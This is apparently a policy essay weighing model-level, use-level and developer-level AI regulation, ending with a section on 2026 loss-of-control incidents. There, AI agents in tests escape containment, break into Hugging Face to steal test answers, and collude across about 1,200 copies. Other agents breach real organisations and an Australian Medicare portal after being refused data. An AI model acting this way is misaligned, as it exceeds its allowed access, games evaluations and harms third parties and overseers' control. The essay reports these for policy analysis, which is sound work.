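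American politicians are moving towards dividing AI regulation between Washington and the states. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to let Washington oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI in the fields they already supervise, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The FRONTIER Act would similarly limit the new duties states can put on developers, but leave in place state rules for the companies and people who use the models.

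## The case for precaution at the level of the model

Supporters of model-level rules start from the fact that rules on use are weakest against a malicious person who works directly with a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made their case early. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the next generation of models might seriously threaten public safety, though they did not think any model then in use could. They also thought governments would find it hard to respond once such a model was available.

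### Why supporters would act before release

Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Its overall error rate falls smoothly as they add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, seem to have appeared suddenly, though other researchers dispute this. Users then discover more abilities. For example, they found that a model solves problems much better if they ask it to reason step by step.

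Developers also struggle to stop a released model from helping people do harm. Attackers keep looking for ways around its refusals, and a developer can't prevent misuse of an ability it doesn't know about.

Dangerous abilities also spread. In 2023, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost vastly less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. That February, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take weights before a model is released. Other scientists reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about two years. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that a regulator who supervises hospitals and power companies will miss some of the gravest risks, because criminals and hostile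 states don't submit to supervision.

Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, made a similar point in testimony to Canadian MPs, published on openparliament.ca. He said nobody can count the end uses of ChatGPT, so regulating them one at a time is a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He limited this argument to the more extreme risks. For other risks, he also wanted rules on applications, and he thought the two kinds of rule were complementary.

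In August 2026 Oli Ritchie made this case for Britain in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, which urged a Labour government under Andy Burnham to create a regulator for the most powerful models. Britain regulates AI at the point of use, and Ritchie thinks this works for many everyday purposes. But he argues that only developers can reduce some harms, such as those from models that start sexual conversations with children, help criminals hack a bank or make a biological weapon, or escape human control.

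He also argues that a duty on developers would save work. A government that wants models to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) can make the request once to a few frontier companies, or thousands of times to the businesses that use their models. The frontier companies have the expertise to act on the request. He points out that cars are subject to rules about driving and also rules about design, such as the seatbelt requirement.

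His case is partly about who decides. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos Preview, and the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5. The British government had no formal say in either decision. The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model and warn people about it, but it can't make a developer cooperate or change anything.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If a clinic's software recommends wrong doses, regulators can withdraw it after the first complaints and write a better rule. They can't wait for an engineered pandemic to learn what rules they need. Druzin and colleagues recall that an ambassador from Vanuatu made a similar argument to climate negotiators in 1991, saying that small islands could not wait for conclusive evidence because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

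They also point out that opponents of AI regulation who cite Sunstein against the precautionary principle omit part of his view. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle supports a large margin of safety where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign a probability to it. On their reading, he doesn't require a measure's benefits to exceed its costs in such cases, only that regulators choose the least costly way to reach their goal.

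That condition resembles the European Commission's test of proportionality, and both favour a filter over a ban if the filter protects as well. Druzin and colleagues go further and would make developers prove safety, because developers hold most of the information. They would also keep a product off the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof does not have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to read precaution that way in a 2010 case about pulp mills. Read literally, their rule would keep every general-purpose model off the market, as the World Charter for Nature would.

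### From the source of a hazard to a restriction

Harris told the MPs that for the extreme risks "you have to regulate the model" because the model is the source of the risk. Much of the case for model-level rules depends on this reasoning, which conflates three questions.

- Where does the hazard arise?
- Who can reduce it most cheaply?
- What restriction is proportionate?

The answers often differ for the same hazard. Those in the table are judgements, and a reader could dispute several of them.

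| Hazard | Where it arises | Who can reduce it most cheaply | Proportionate restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot starts a sexual conversation with a child | In the model's training and in the product built on it | The developer, by testing and retraining | No release to children until the developer fixes it |
| Someone steals the weights | On the developer's computers | The developer | Security standards, which cost users nothing |
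| A fraudster sends phishing emails | In the fraudster's plan | Email services and browsers | Fraud law, and little or nothing on the model |
| Someone makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate | In the abuser's choice | Often the developer of the image generator | A filter, plus penalties for the abuser |
| A trained biologist seeks help with a deadlier pathogen | In the model's ability and the biologist's laboratory | The developer for the advice, suppliers for the materials | A safeguard on such requests, and withholding the model if the safeguard fails and the added danger is large |

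With the deepfake, the harm comes from what a person chooses to do, yet the developer may still be able to prevent it at the lowest cost. With stolen weights, the model is the hazard and the developer is plainly responsible, but the right measure does not restrict what customers can do. Supporters of model-level rules can therefore show that developers are responsible without having justified any restriction on use.

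Even the source of the hazard can be hard to identify. Anderljung and colleagues accept, as Narayanan and Kapoor later argued, that whether a model's action is harmful may depend on context the developer can't see. Anderljung and colleagues would also call an ability dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. The help that Amazon's bypass drew from Fable 5 probably did not add that much.

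The word "model" is also ambiguous. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes limiting it to the trained parameters and their architecture, and treats filters, memory and tools as parts of a larger system. Companies don't always use the word this way. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, describes safety filters that belong to the product. The distinction matters when another company turns the same model into an agent by adding memory and tools. If the law doesn't define where the model ends, regulators may assign a duty to a company that can't carry it out, to two companies at once, or to none.

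Some of Ritchie's examples hold up better than others against these questions. Developers are clearly the best people to stop a model from making sexual approaches to children. But a bank can repair its own software, and suppliers can screen DNA orders, as Anderljung and colleagues themselves recommend. "Only the developer" is therefore too strong for hacking and biological weapons, although it may still be cheapest to start with the developer.

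Ritchie's argument about saving work is better. A few developers can test for jailbreaks with less work than thousands of clinics, lenders and employers can, and they can also retrain a model that fails. But this saves work only if regulators then stop requiring those businesses to run the same tests, and he proposes to add the new duty to the existing rules.

The seatbelt comparison helps to explain why the developer should act. It is much less useful for judging how severe the precautions should be, because a seatbelt doesn't stop anyone driving to work. For that, Ritchie compares AI to a plane. If its engineers thought it had a one-in-five chance of crashing and still wanted to sell it, he writes, governments would regulate its design. He takes the odds from remarks by the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation". He argues that they believe such things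 and carry on anyway. An aviation regulator would ground that plane, and could do so knowing that passengers had others to take.

### A ladder of model-level measures

"Regulating the model" can mean anything from filling in a form to deleting the weights. The measures below run from mild to severe.

| Measure | Beneficial uses it costs | Evidence its supporters ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None directly | A plausible chance that models of this kind could become dangerous |
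| Testing before release | All uses of the new model while testing lasts | The same, though Ritchie also cites abilities that models already have |
| Staged release | Uses by people outside the early groups | An inconclusive test for light limits, a discovered danger for strict ones |
| Licence or power to block | All uses during the review, and all future uses if the regulator refuses | Signs of possible large-scale harm, and reason to think milder rules inadequate |
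| Prohibition | All uses of that model, though older models remain | A severe risk that safeguards can't reduce with high confidence |

Disclosure means that a company tells a regulator about its model, how it developed the model and what went wrong with it. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could expand disclosure immediately, both for frontier models and for AI in general. The main danger is that hostile states may steal the information, so Anderljung and colleagues would have regulators collect only what they need. Even Ball, who opposes licensing, wants a national transparency standard for the most serious risks.

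A testing duty requires the developer, and preferably outsiders too, to look for dangerous abilities and to check whether the model does what people intend. The tests provide evidence but cause a delay. Many frontier companies have already promised the British government such tests under voluntary principles agreed in Seoul, and Ritchie mainly wants to make the promise enforceable. Because companies may tell the AI Security Institute less if a regulator might use the information against them, he would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they share. He is equally concerned that voluntary cooperation will fade as models become more dangerous, partly because a company that has received a warning may face negligence claims. An October 2026 opinion piece in the Observer likewise argues that laboratories should go on developing models as fast as they like but face a check before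 selling them, as drug companies do.

Under staged release, a model's test results determine who can use it and on what terms. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate this with a series of assistants. One reads biology papers as well as a person does but has no new ideas. Tests find no danger in it, but considerable uncertainty remains. The developer would keep its weights from high-risk parties and monitor its use for perhaps a year, so ordinary customers would lose nothing. Another assistant can help design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them. Its developer would check customers' identities, limit further training and forbid some applications. A refinement of this approach sets tiers of access for each hazardous domain. In both examples, people who want to download the weights lose more than people who use the model through the developer.

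If the regulator does nothing, a company that needs a licence cannot release its model, whereas a company subject only to a power to block can release it once the notice period ends. American drug law has moved from a power to block towards a licence. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to stop an unsafe drug, and amendments in 1962 gave it 180 days and added clinical trials. *Certified Safe* proposes a licence for AI models based on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission to begin a very large training run. During the run, the regulator would set requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions of use.

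Suppose developers release ten frontier models a year, a full review takes three months, and each month of delay costs a model's users $100 million (these figures are invented). Requiring a licence would delay all ten models for three months, at a cost of $3 billion a year. A regulator with the power to block models might instead screen each for a month and hold only two for the full three, which comes to 14 months of delay, or $1.4 billion. The licence is worth the extra $1.6 billion a year only if the full review catches dangers that a month's screening misses. If screening would let through one catastrophic model every ten years, the licence is worth it when the catastrophe costs more than $16 billion, and a pandemic would easily cost that. If it would let one through every thousand years, the catastrophe would have to cost more than $1.6 trillion.

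Supporters of precaution have responded to the objection that it delays the benefits of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a book chapter on British policy, argues that most of the economic gains will come from applying AI rather than developing it. This helps if the applications can run on existing models, but delaying a new model also delays any use that needs it, such as a search for flaws that older models overlook. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes scaling oversight to risk, so that regulators don't slow low-risk training runs. Only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky systems, and governments might make access to the newest AI chips conditional on participation.

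Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that requiring them for the systems of 2023 could be excessive. They reserve prohibition for something like an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a Covid-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself. They say the developer should not release such a model and should consider deleting it. This standard is demanding because it requires a finding about a particular model. Druzin and colleagues, though often on the same side of the debate, would withhold authorisation without such a finding, because the harm could be extinction.

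A national ban also can't keep out a virus made abroad with a foreign model, and it might leave the country without the model that could help find a cure. Ritchie concedes some of this. He replies that an attacker whose virus fails can try again, while a late vaccine is a disaster, so access to the model may not help defenders much. But a national ban works well against a chatbot that can easily be talked into sexual conversation with a child.

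### Objections to licensing

The agency would not have to handle every risk of a general-purpose technology, which Ball argues no single body could do. Anderljung and colleagues limit it to severe threats to public safety and leave the rest to other regulators. *Certified Safe* adds that there are few models to examine because they cost so much to build.

The reply resolves the workload problem, but an agency that examines only pathogens and hacking could still refuse a whole model, blocking its uses in every other field. Anderljung and colleagues say that a decision about release should consider benefits as well as risks, but an agency that weighs all the benefits has to understand all the uses, so Ball's objection applies again. The scope is manageable if the agency usually orders better safeguards and rarely refuses a model.

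Someone also has to specify the requirements a model must meet. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year, but engineers know a great deal about why planes crash. For AI, it lists the lack of a complete set of requirements, and of reliable experiments to test them, among the main difficulties. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) would therefore begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, supervise developers closely, and add detailed rules later. They assume that developers know best how to improve safety but have different incentives from the public, and that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them.

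This is a sensible way to learn, but it gives officials a lot of discretion in the early years. Ball fears that discretion because both the AI industry and its opponents would press a licensing body for favourable decisions, and he thinks the technology is too fundamental to put so much power in one place. He would rather have government testing and a network of private organisations that inspect developers and verify their claims. He therefore accepts most of the aims of the lower half of the ladder but objects to the power to refuse a licence.

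Advocates of licensing share the worry that it entrenches large companies. Anderljung and colleagues list the concentration of power among their uncertainties, along with the risk that industry will capture the regulator. The suspicion is natural when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported approval schemes, as *Certified Safe* records. Supporters would exempt everyone below a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that a threshold based on the cost of computing could confine the rules to developers with a lot of capital. Other thresholds might use a model's performance at finding software flaws, or its number of commercial users.

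A threshold protects start-ups well but smaller frontier companies less well. If testing costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. A threshold also doesn't help developers of open-weight models, who can't comply with a duty to keep a filter in place, whatever their size. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises a deeper problem. In its model of diminishing returns, the advantage of very large systems over small ones shrinks over time, so systems below any fixed threshold could eventually have dangerous abilities. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, and the rules would reach the small developers they were meant to spare. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this, writing that if millions of people could build frontier models, it might be better to regulate use and protect against dangerous uses.

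Howard's objection that nobody can foresee every use also applies to testing before release. Supporters agree that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, but say that a test has to look for only a few abilities. In 1937 an American drug company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. A single toxicity test would have caught the poison without anyone having to foresee every patient.

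Testing an AI model is less conclusive than testing for a poison. A toxicologist who finds antifreeze can stop looking, but a tester who fails to get dangerous help out of a model may only have prompted it badly, and customers may later add tools or training that bring the ability out. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore repeat a light version of the assessment every three months or so and require developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. The test before release is then less decisive for a model the developer hosts, because the developer can correct a mistake. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so they would have developers hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until release is demonstrably safe.

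## The case for regulating developers instead of models or uses

A law that requires tests before release has to define which models it covers, and legislators have usually set a numerical threshold. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Dean Ball once accepted a threshold of this kind for reporting duties, but in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the large companies that build the most powerful AI instead of classifying models. They counted five to ten such companies in the United States. Their proposal covers only severe new risks at the frontier and leaves crimes such as identity fraud to other laws.

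### Why they reject the other two targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. Companies that made, distributed or used AI would have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any system that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. The bill also covered the small decisions that lead up to a final one. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might therefore have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to deter some companies from using AI and to leave decisions about using it to senior managers in the rest, although new technologies spread best when many people experiment with them.

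HB 1709 was an unusually broad bill, so it is weak evidence against a narrow rule, such as one on software that recommends drug doses. The other objection to regulating uses applies to narrow rules too. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't detect the problem and may be the people it deceives.

Their objection to model rules draws on what happened to SB 1047's threshold. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used too little computing power for the bill to cover it. Models like these also do better when they get more computing power during inference, the stage when they answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the thresholds in current rules, including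 the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations, do not count inference at all.

The training threshold made more sense when a model's scale largely determined its ability. As Caputo (2025) explains, regulators could track the companies buying resources for huge training runs, predict roughly what the resulting models would do, and leave users alone. Now even the amount of training is hard to determine. Developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs and try techniques that don't work, and a regulator has to decide which of these count. Two states could decide differently, so the same model might be covered by the law in one but not the other.

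Software added to models causes a further problem. Suppose a developer's best model can work on its own for long periods but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model at the same company has it. Neither is very dangerous alone, but connecting them creates a danger that a test of either model may miss.

A law could use dangerous abilities as its trigger instead of a numerical threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This is a good argument against that trigger, though someone still has to test o1-mini. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, expects every numerical threshold to become obsolete and wants legislators to make them easy to update. In comments from 2025, it still preferred computing thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based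 on the developer.

### A billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and some enacted laws use a company's revenue. The research must aim at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker's driving software would not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider a hybrid, in which training a single model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations brings the whole company under the law.

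Budgets change more slowly than training methods, and a company knows its budget before it knows what a model can do, so it can prepare to comply. A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators and courts already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious.

Developers could more easily avoid regulation through accounting. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide much of their work if the rules count only complete training runs and leave out repeated computation and abandoned versions. A hypothetical company that spends $400 million on final training runs, $500 million on experiments and failures, and $300 million on generating data would cross the $1 billion threshold only if all three count. A threshold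 based on research spending captures this work better than one based on training compute, because research spending ordinarily includes failures. But a company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers still has to divide their cost between the two, and it will prefer the division that keeps it below the threshold.

### What a covered company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties largely open, partly because they may disagree with each other about them, but they endorse some form of transparency. A covered company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and what tests it had run. Between reports, it might have to disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide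 whether a modified model counts as a new one, and the duty would also cover models that only the company's staff use.

Stricter versions of developer regulation would require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. Under the strictest version, the government could oversee AI laboratories as it does nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

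Rules on the company can also cover dangers that no test of a model would find, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a powerful training method that the company has not yet used. Like security standards for weights, such rules don't limit what customers can do with the model. This is the proposal's best answer to the problem of breadth, since it addresses hazards in the company's conduct by restricting that conduct.

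This advantage depends on the duties being mild, however. A nuclear-style licence could keep everyone from using a model, even if the requirement applied to developers instead of models or uses. Lutnick's letter in June 2026 went to one company, but it ended every use of two models.

### Banks, insurers and drug makers

American law often regulates the company when its products change quickly. Many banks and insurers face requirements that depend on their size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Drug law instead regulates each product, because drugs take years to develop and the process barely changes. A drug company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, whereas a failure elsewhere in a bank's business can suddenly make a safe product risky.

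Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier model is like the bank's product. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on it while attackers keep looking for new ways to manipulate it, so its safety depends on what the developer does every day.

The comparison suits a hosted model, but an open-weight model is closer to the shipped pill. The comparison also supports a size threshold for some dangers better than for others. A large bank threatens the economy because so many people depend on it, and the same is true of an assistant that thousands of businesses have built into their software. But a single user who gets a model's help with a pathogen is enough to create a danger, so the developer's size hardly matters in that case.

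### A safety management system

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related proposal in Fortune in May 2026. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that a certificate issued before release can't cover what a system will do with a tool invented after the tests. He wants an "AI Safety Management System" in which independent assessors keep examining how AI behaves in real use. Obligations would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get legal protection. Stoica co-founded the AI companies Databricks and Anyscale, so he has an interest in which rules legislators choose.

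Airlines already have safety management systems. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes American rules that require an operator to check that it follows its own risk controls, look for new hazards, evaluate whether the system works and correct what doesn't. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August.

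The aviation rule puts these duties on a "certificate holder", though, so the continuous checks are in addition to certification. Stoica also accepts testing before release as a baseline. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model before release and continued evaluation afterwards. The two sides mostly disagree about whether anyone should have the power to stop a release.

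Stoica would aim the rules at "demonstrable harms" and punish only conduct that would be illegal for a human. This works for fraud or dosing errors, but a developer may get no near miss to learn from before an engineered pandemic. His comparison with people also overlooks that society controls who may work with smallpox, even though it doesn't imprison everyone who could commit a crime.

### Who checks the company

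A company that manages its own safety will also report on it, and officials may lack the expertise to judge those reports. In April 2026, Ball proposed using private inspectors instead of a licensing agency. The inspectors would check whether safeguards work as claimed. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which already study frontier models, are early examples. Such inspectors could also answer federal officials' questions about national security.

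One reason to license private verifiers instead of relying on government testers, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, is that the necessary tests don't exist yet and a paid profession would attract money to develop them. That is plausible, but without those tests, a verifier today can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and guards its weights as it says, but not that the model is safe. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add that developers might tune their models to pass required tests without making them safer.

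Developers also need a reason to accept regulation. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises an earlier proposal by Ball, in which the government would license private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be safe from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would be a large benefit to developers, but victims of misuse could no longer sue them over ordinary carelessness. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht doubts that the scheme would work when it mattered most, because a company that believed it was about to change the world might not care about lawsuits and could opt out.

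California has adopted a weaker version. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee that doesn't depend on the result, but one that hopes for repeat business still has some reason to be lenient. An audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, so victims keep their claims and developers gain much less than under Ball's proposal.

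### When a small firm catches up

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their trigger may cover too few developers. The California report makes the same objection to developer-level thresholds in general, citing China's DeepSeek as a small company with a highly influential model. It also warns that such thresholds could cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, but a trigger limited to spending on general-purpose AI mostly avoids this problem.

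Regulators could measure performance instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The table compares how three triggers would probably treat four cases.

| Case | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Within a year of the best models |
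|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's small reasoning model, such as o1-mini in 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| A start-up that matches the best models cheaply | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| An open project whose model is two years behind but can help someone grow a pathogen | Depends on its size | Not covered | Not covered |
| A carmaker's driving software | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

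The open project is the hardest case. Its model is just as able to help with a pathogen after a better model appears elsewhere, so any trigger that moves with the frontier will eventually stop covering it. There will be more such projects as capable models get cheaper to build.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to risks from models behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would endanger personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work for long without close cooperation between countries. They recommend massive spending on making critical infrastructure more resilient, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but they still think rules on the largest developers would be necessary. If those companies usually reach a dangerous ability first, their reports would give everyone else advance warning,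 though this would help only if hospitals and laboratories acted on it before cheaper models gained the same ability.

### Which hazards a company must manage

A regulator that uses company size to decide whom to supervise still has to decide what to look for. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested disclosure duty refers to "certain forms of severe harm" without listing them. SB 1047 was more specific, and covered mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball's 2026 essay names cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous systems that operate over long periods. Replying to Ball in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Kristian Stout (2026) writes that the hard question about any AI rule is where the risk attaches and whether the remedy is aimed at that point.

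If the law names no hazards, each company will write its own list and have a commercial reason to keep it short. If the law names everything from biased hiring to job losses, companies will have to track how their customers use their models, and the law will start to resemble HB 1709.

If an entity-based law names pathogens as a risk that developers must address, each developer can choose how to restrict its models, whether by filtering answers, vetting customers or withholding the model. That flexibility is often sensible, but a company that faces penalties for missing a danger, and none for turning away a vaccine researcher, will tend to block too much. Competition for customers reduces this tendency, but only weakly in a field with few customers. A regulator could correct some of the remaining problem by requiring companies to report how many legitimate requests they refuse, along with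 their incidents.

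## Loss-of-control hazards that rules on use do not reach

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised limits in ways its operators can't readily stop. Unlike the use of a model to help create pathogens or ransomware or commit fraud, it doesn't require a person who wants to do harm, and it can happen before the developer has sold the model to anyone.

### Why there is no use to regulate

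A use-based rule applies when somebody chooses to use a model for something, such as recommending drug doses or forging prescriptions. During training and testing, there is usually no customer to make that choice. The developer gives the model practice tasks, often running many copies at once, and some of these copies are agents, which act on their own by running code or visiting websites. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, nobody intended that, and the model was being used only for the practice task. A rule triggered by a sale is even harder to apply, since developers build some models purely for research.

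Supporters of use-based rules could reply that testing is a use. Howard, who wants to regulate deployment, already counts a model as deployed when its developer connects it to inputs and outputs inside its own company. Lawmakers could list hacking tests as a high-risk use and require developers to isolate them. Such a rule would have covered the 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and Anthropic. But the agent in Australia was researching public spending on medicines, which legislators would not think to list. A rule broad enough to cover that task would cover nearly everything a developer does with its models, so it would in effect be an entity-based rule.

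### The incidents of 2026

The last column of the table gives the kind of rule that could have applied, whether or not any government had one in force.

| Incident | Date | Stage of the model's life | Who was harmed | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | From 11 July | Testing, mostly of a model that OpenAI never meant to release | Hugging Face, the holders of four accounts on other services, and OpenAI | Entity-based duties to contain tests and report incidents, or a model-level rule that begins before release |
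| Anthropic's hacking tests | From April, disclosed on 30 July | Testing, with an outside partner | Three organisations | The same, extended to the partner |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Testing of an unreleased model, by OpenAI's account | Services Australia, a government agency | An entity-based duty to monitor agents and report incidents quickly |

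On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models, running as agents, escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They obtained some private data and login credentials, and also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model.

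METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the dangers of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

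The agents began exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of them late that month. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Testing resumed, the agents got out again on 8 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. A rule that took effect at release would have applied to Sol from 9 July, when it was released to the public, and never to the main model.

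Anthropic then checked its own hacking tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were told to break into a fictional target and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. The June export order limited who could use Mythos 5, but limits on customers do not affect what a model does in its developer's tests.

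The Australian agent was working on an ordinary research task. When one agency refused to give it some data, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

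OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, when it used an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

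These incidents fit the first half of the definition of loss of control better than the second. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day its alarm went off, and Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Both companies could stop their agents, but they didn't know about the incidents for days or months.

### What general law can do afterwards

Existing law still applies to a developer whose agent breaks into someone's systems. On 4 August a group of State attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. That supports Perault's claim that much of the necessary law already exists.

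Criminal law is a worse fit because it usually depends on intent. LawAI argues that prosecutors could try to apply the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to these incidents. Courts would then have to decide whose intent counts when a company's software does something that nobody at the company wanted. LawAI proposes that Congress extend the statute to developers who recklessly cause a break-in through their agents.

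Australia's government has chosen a similar approach. In November it accepted a rapid review's 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of AI incidents. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the review also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm, if the company took no reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence could apply even if the model had no buyers or users. But a company can't know which steps are reasonable until someone defines them, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) notes that the government's statement sets no deadlines or penalties and doesn't define a model that is out of control.

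### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their systems and to report a dangerous incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Department of Homeland Security could then order proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, but Tom's Hardware points out that the department's power would probably not cover an identical event.

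The obstacle is that a covered incident must, by definition, happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The July breach began in a structured test. Without the exclusion it would almost certainly have qualified, because the bill counts a system's pursuit of a goal its developer did not intend as a loss of control.

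A government lawyer could answer that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters presumably weren't thinking of agents escaping from a test.

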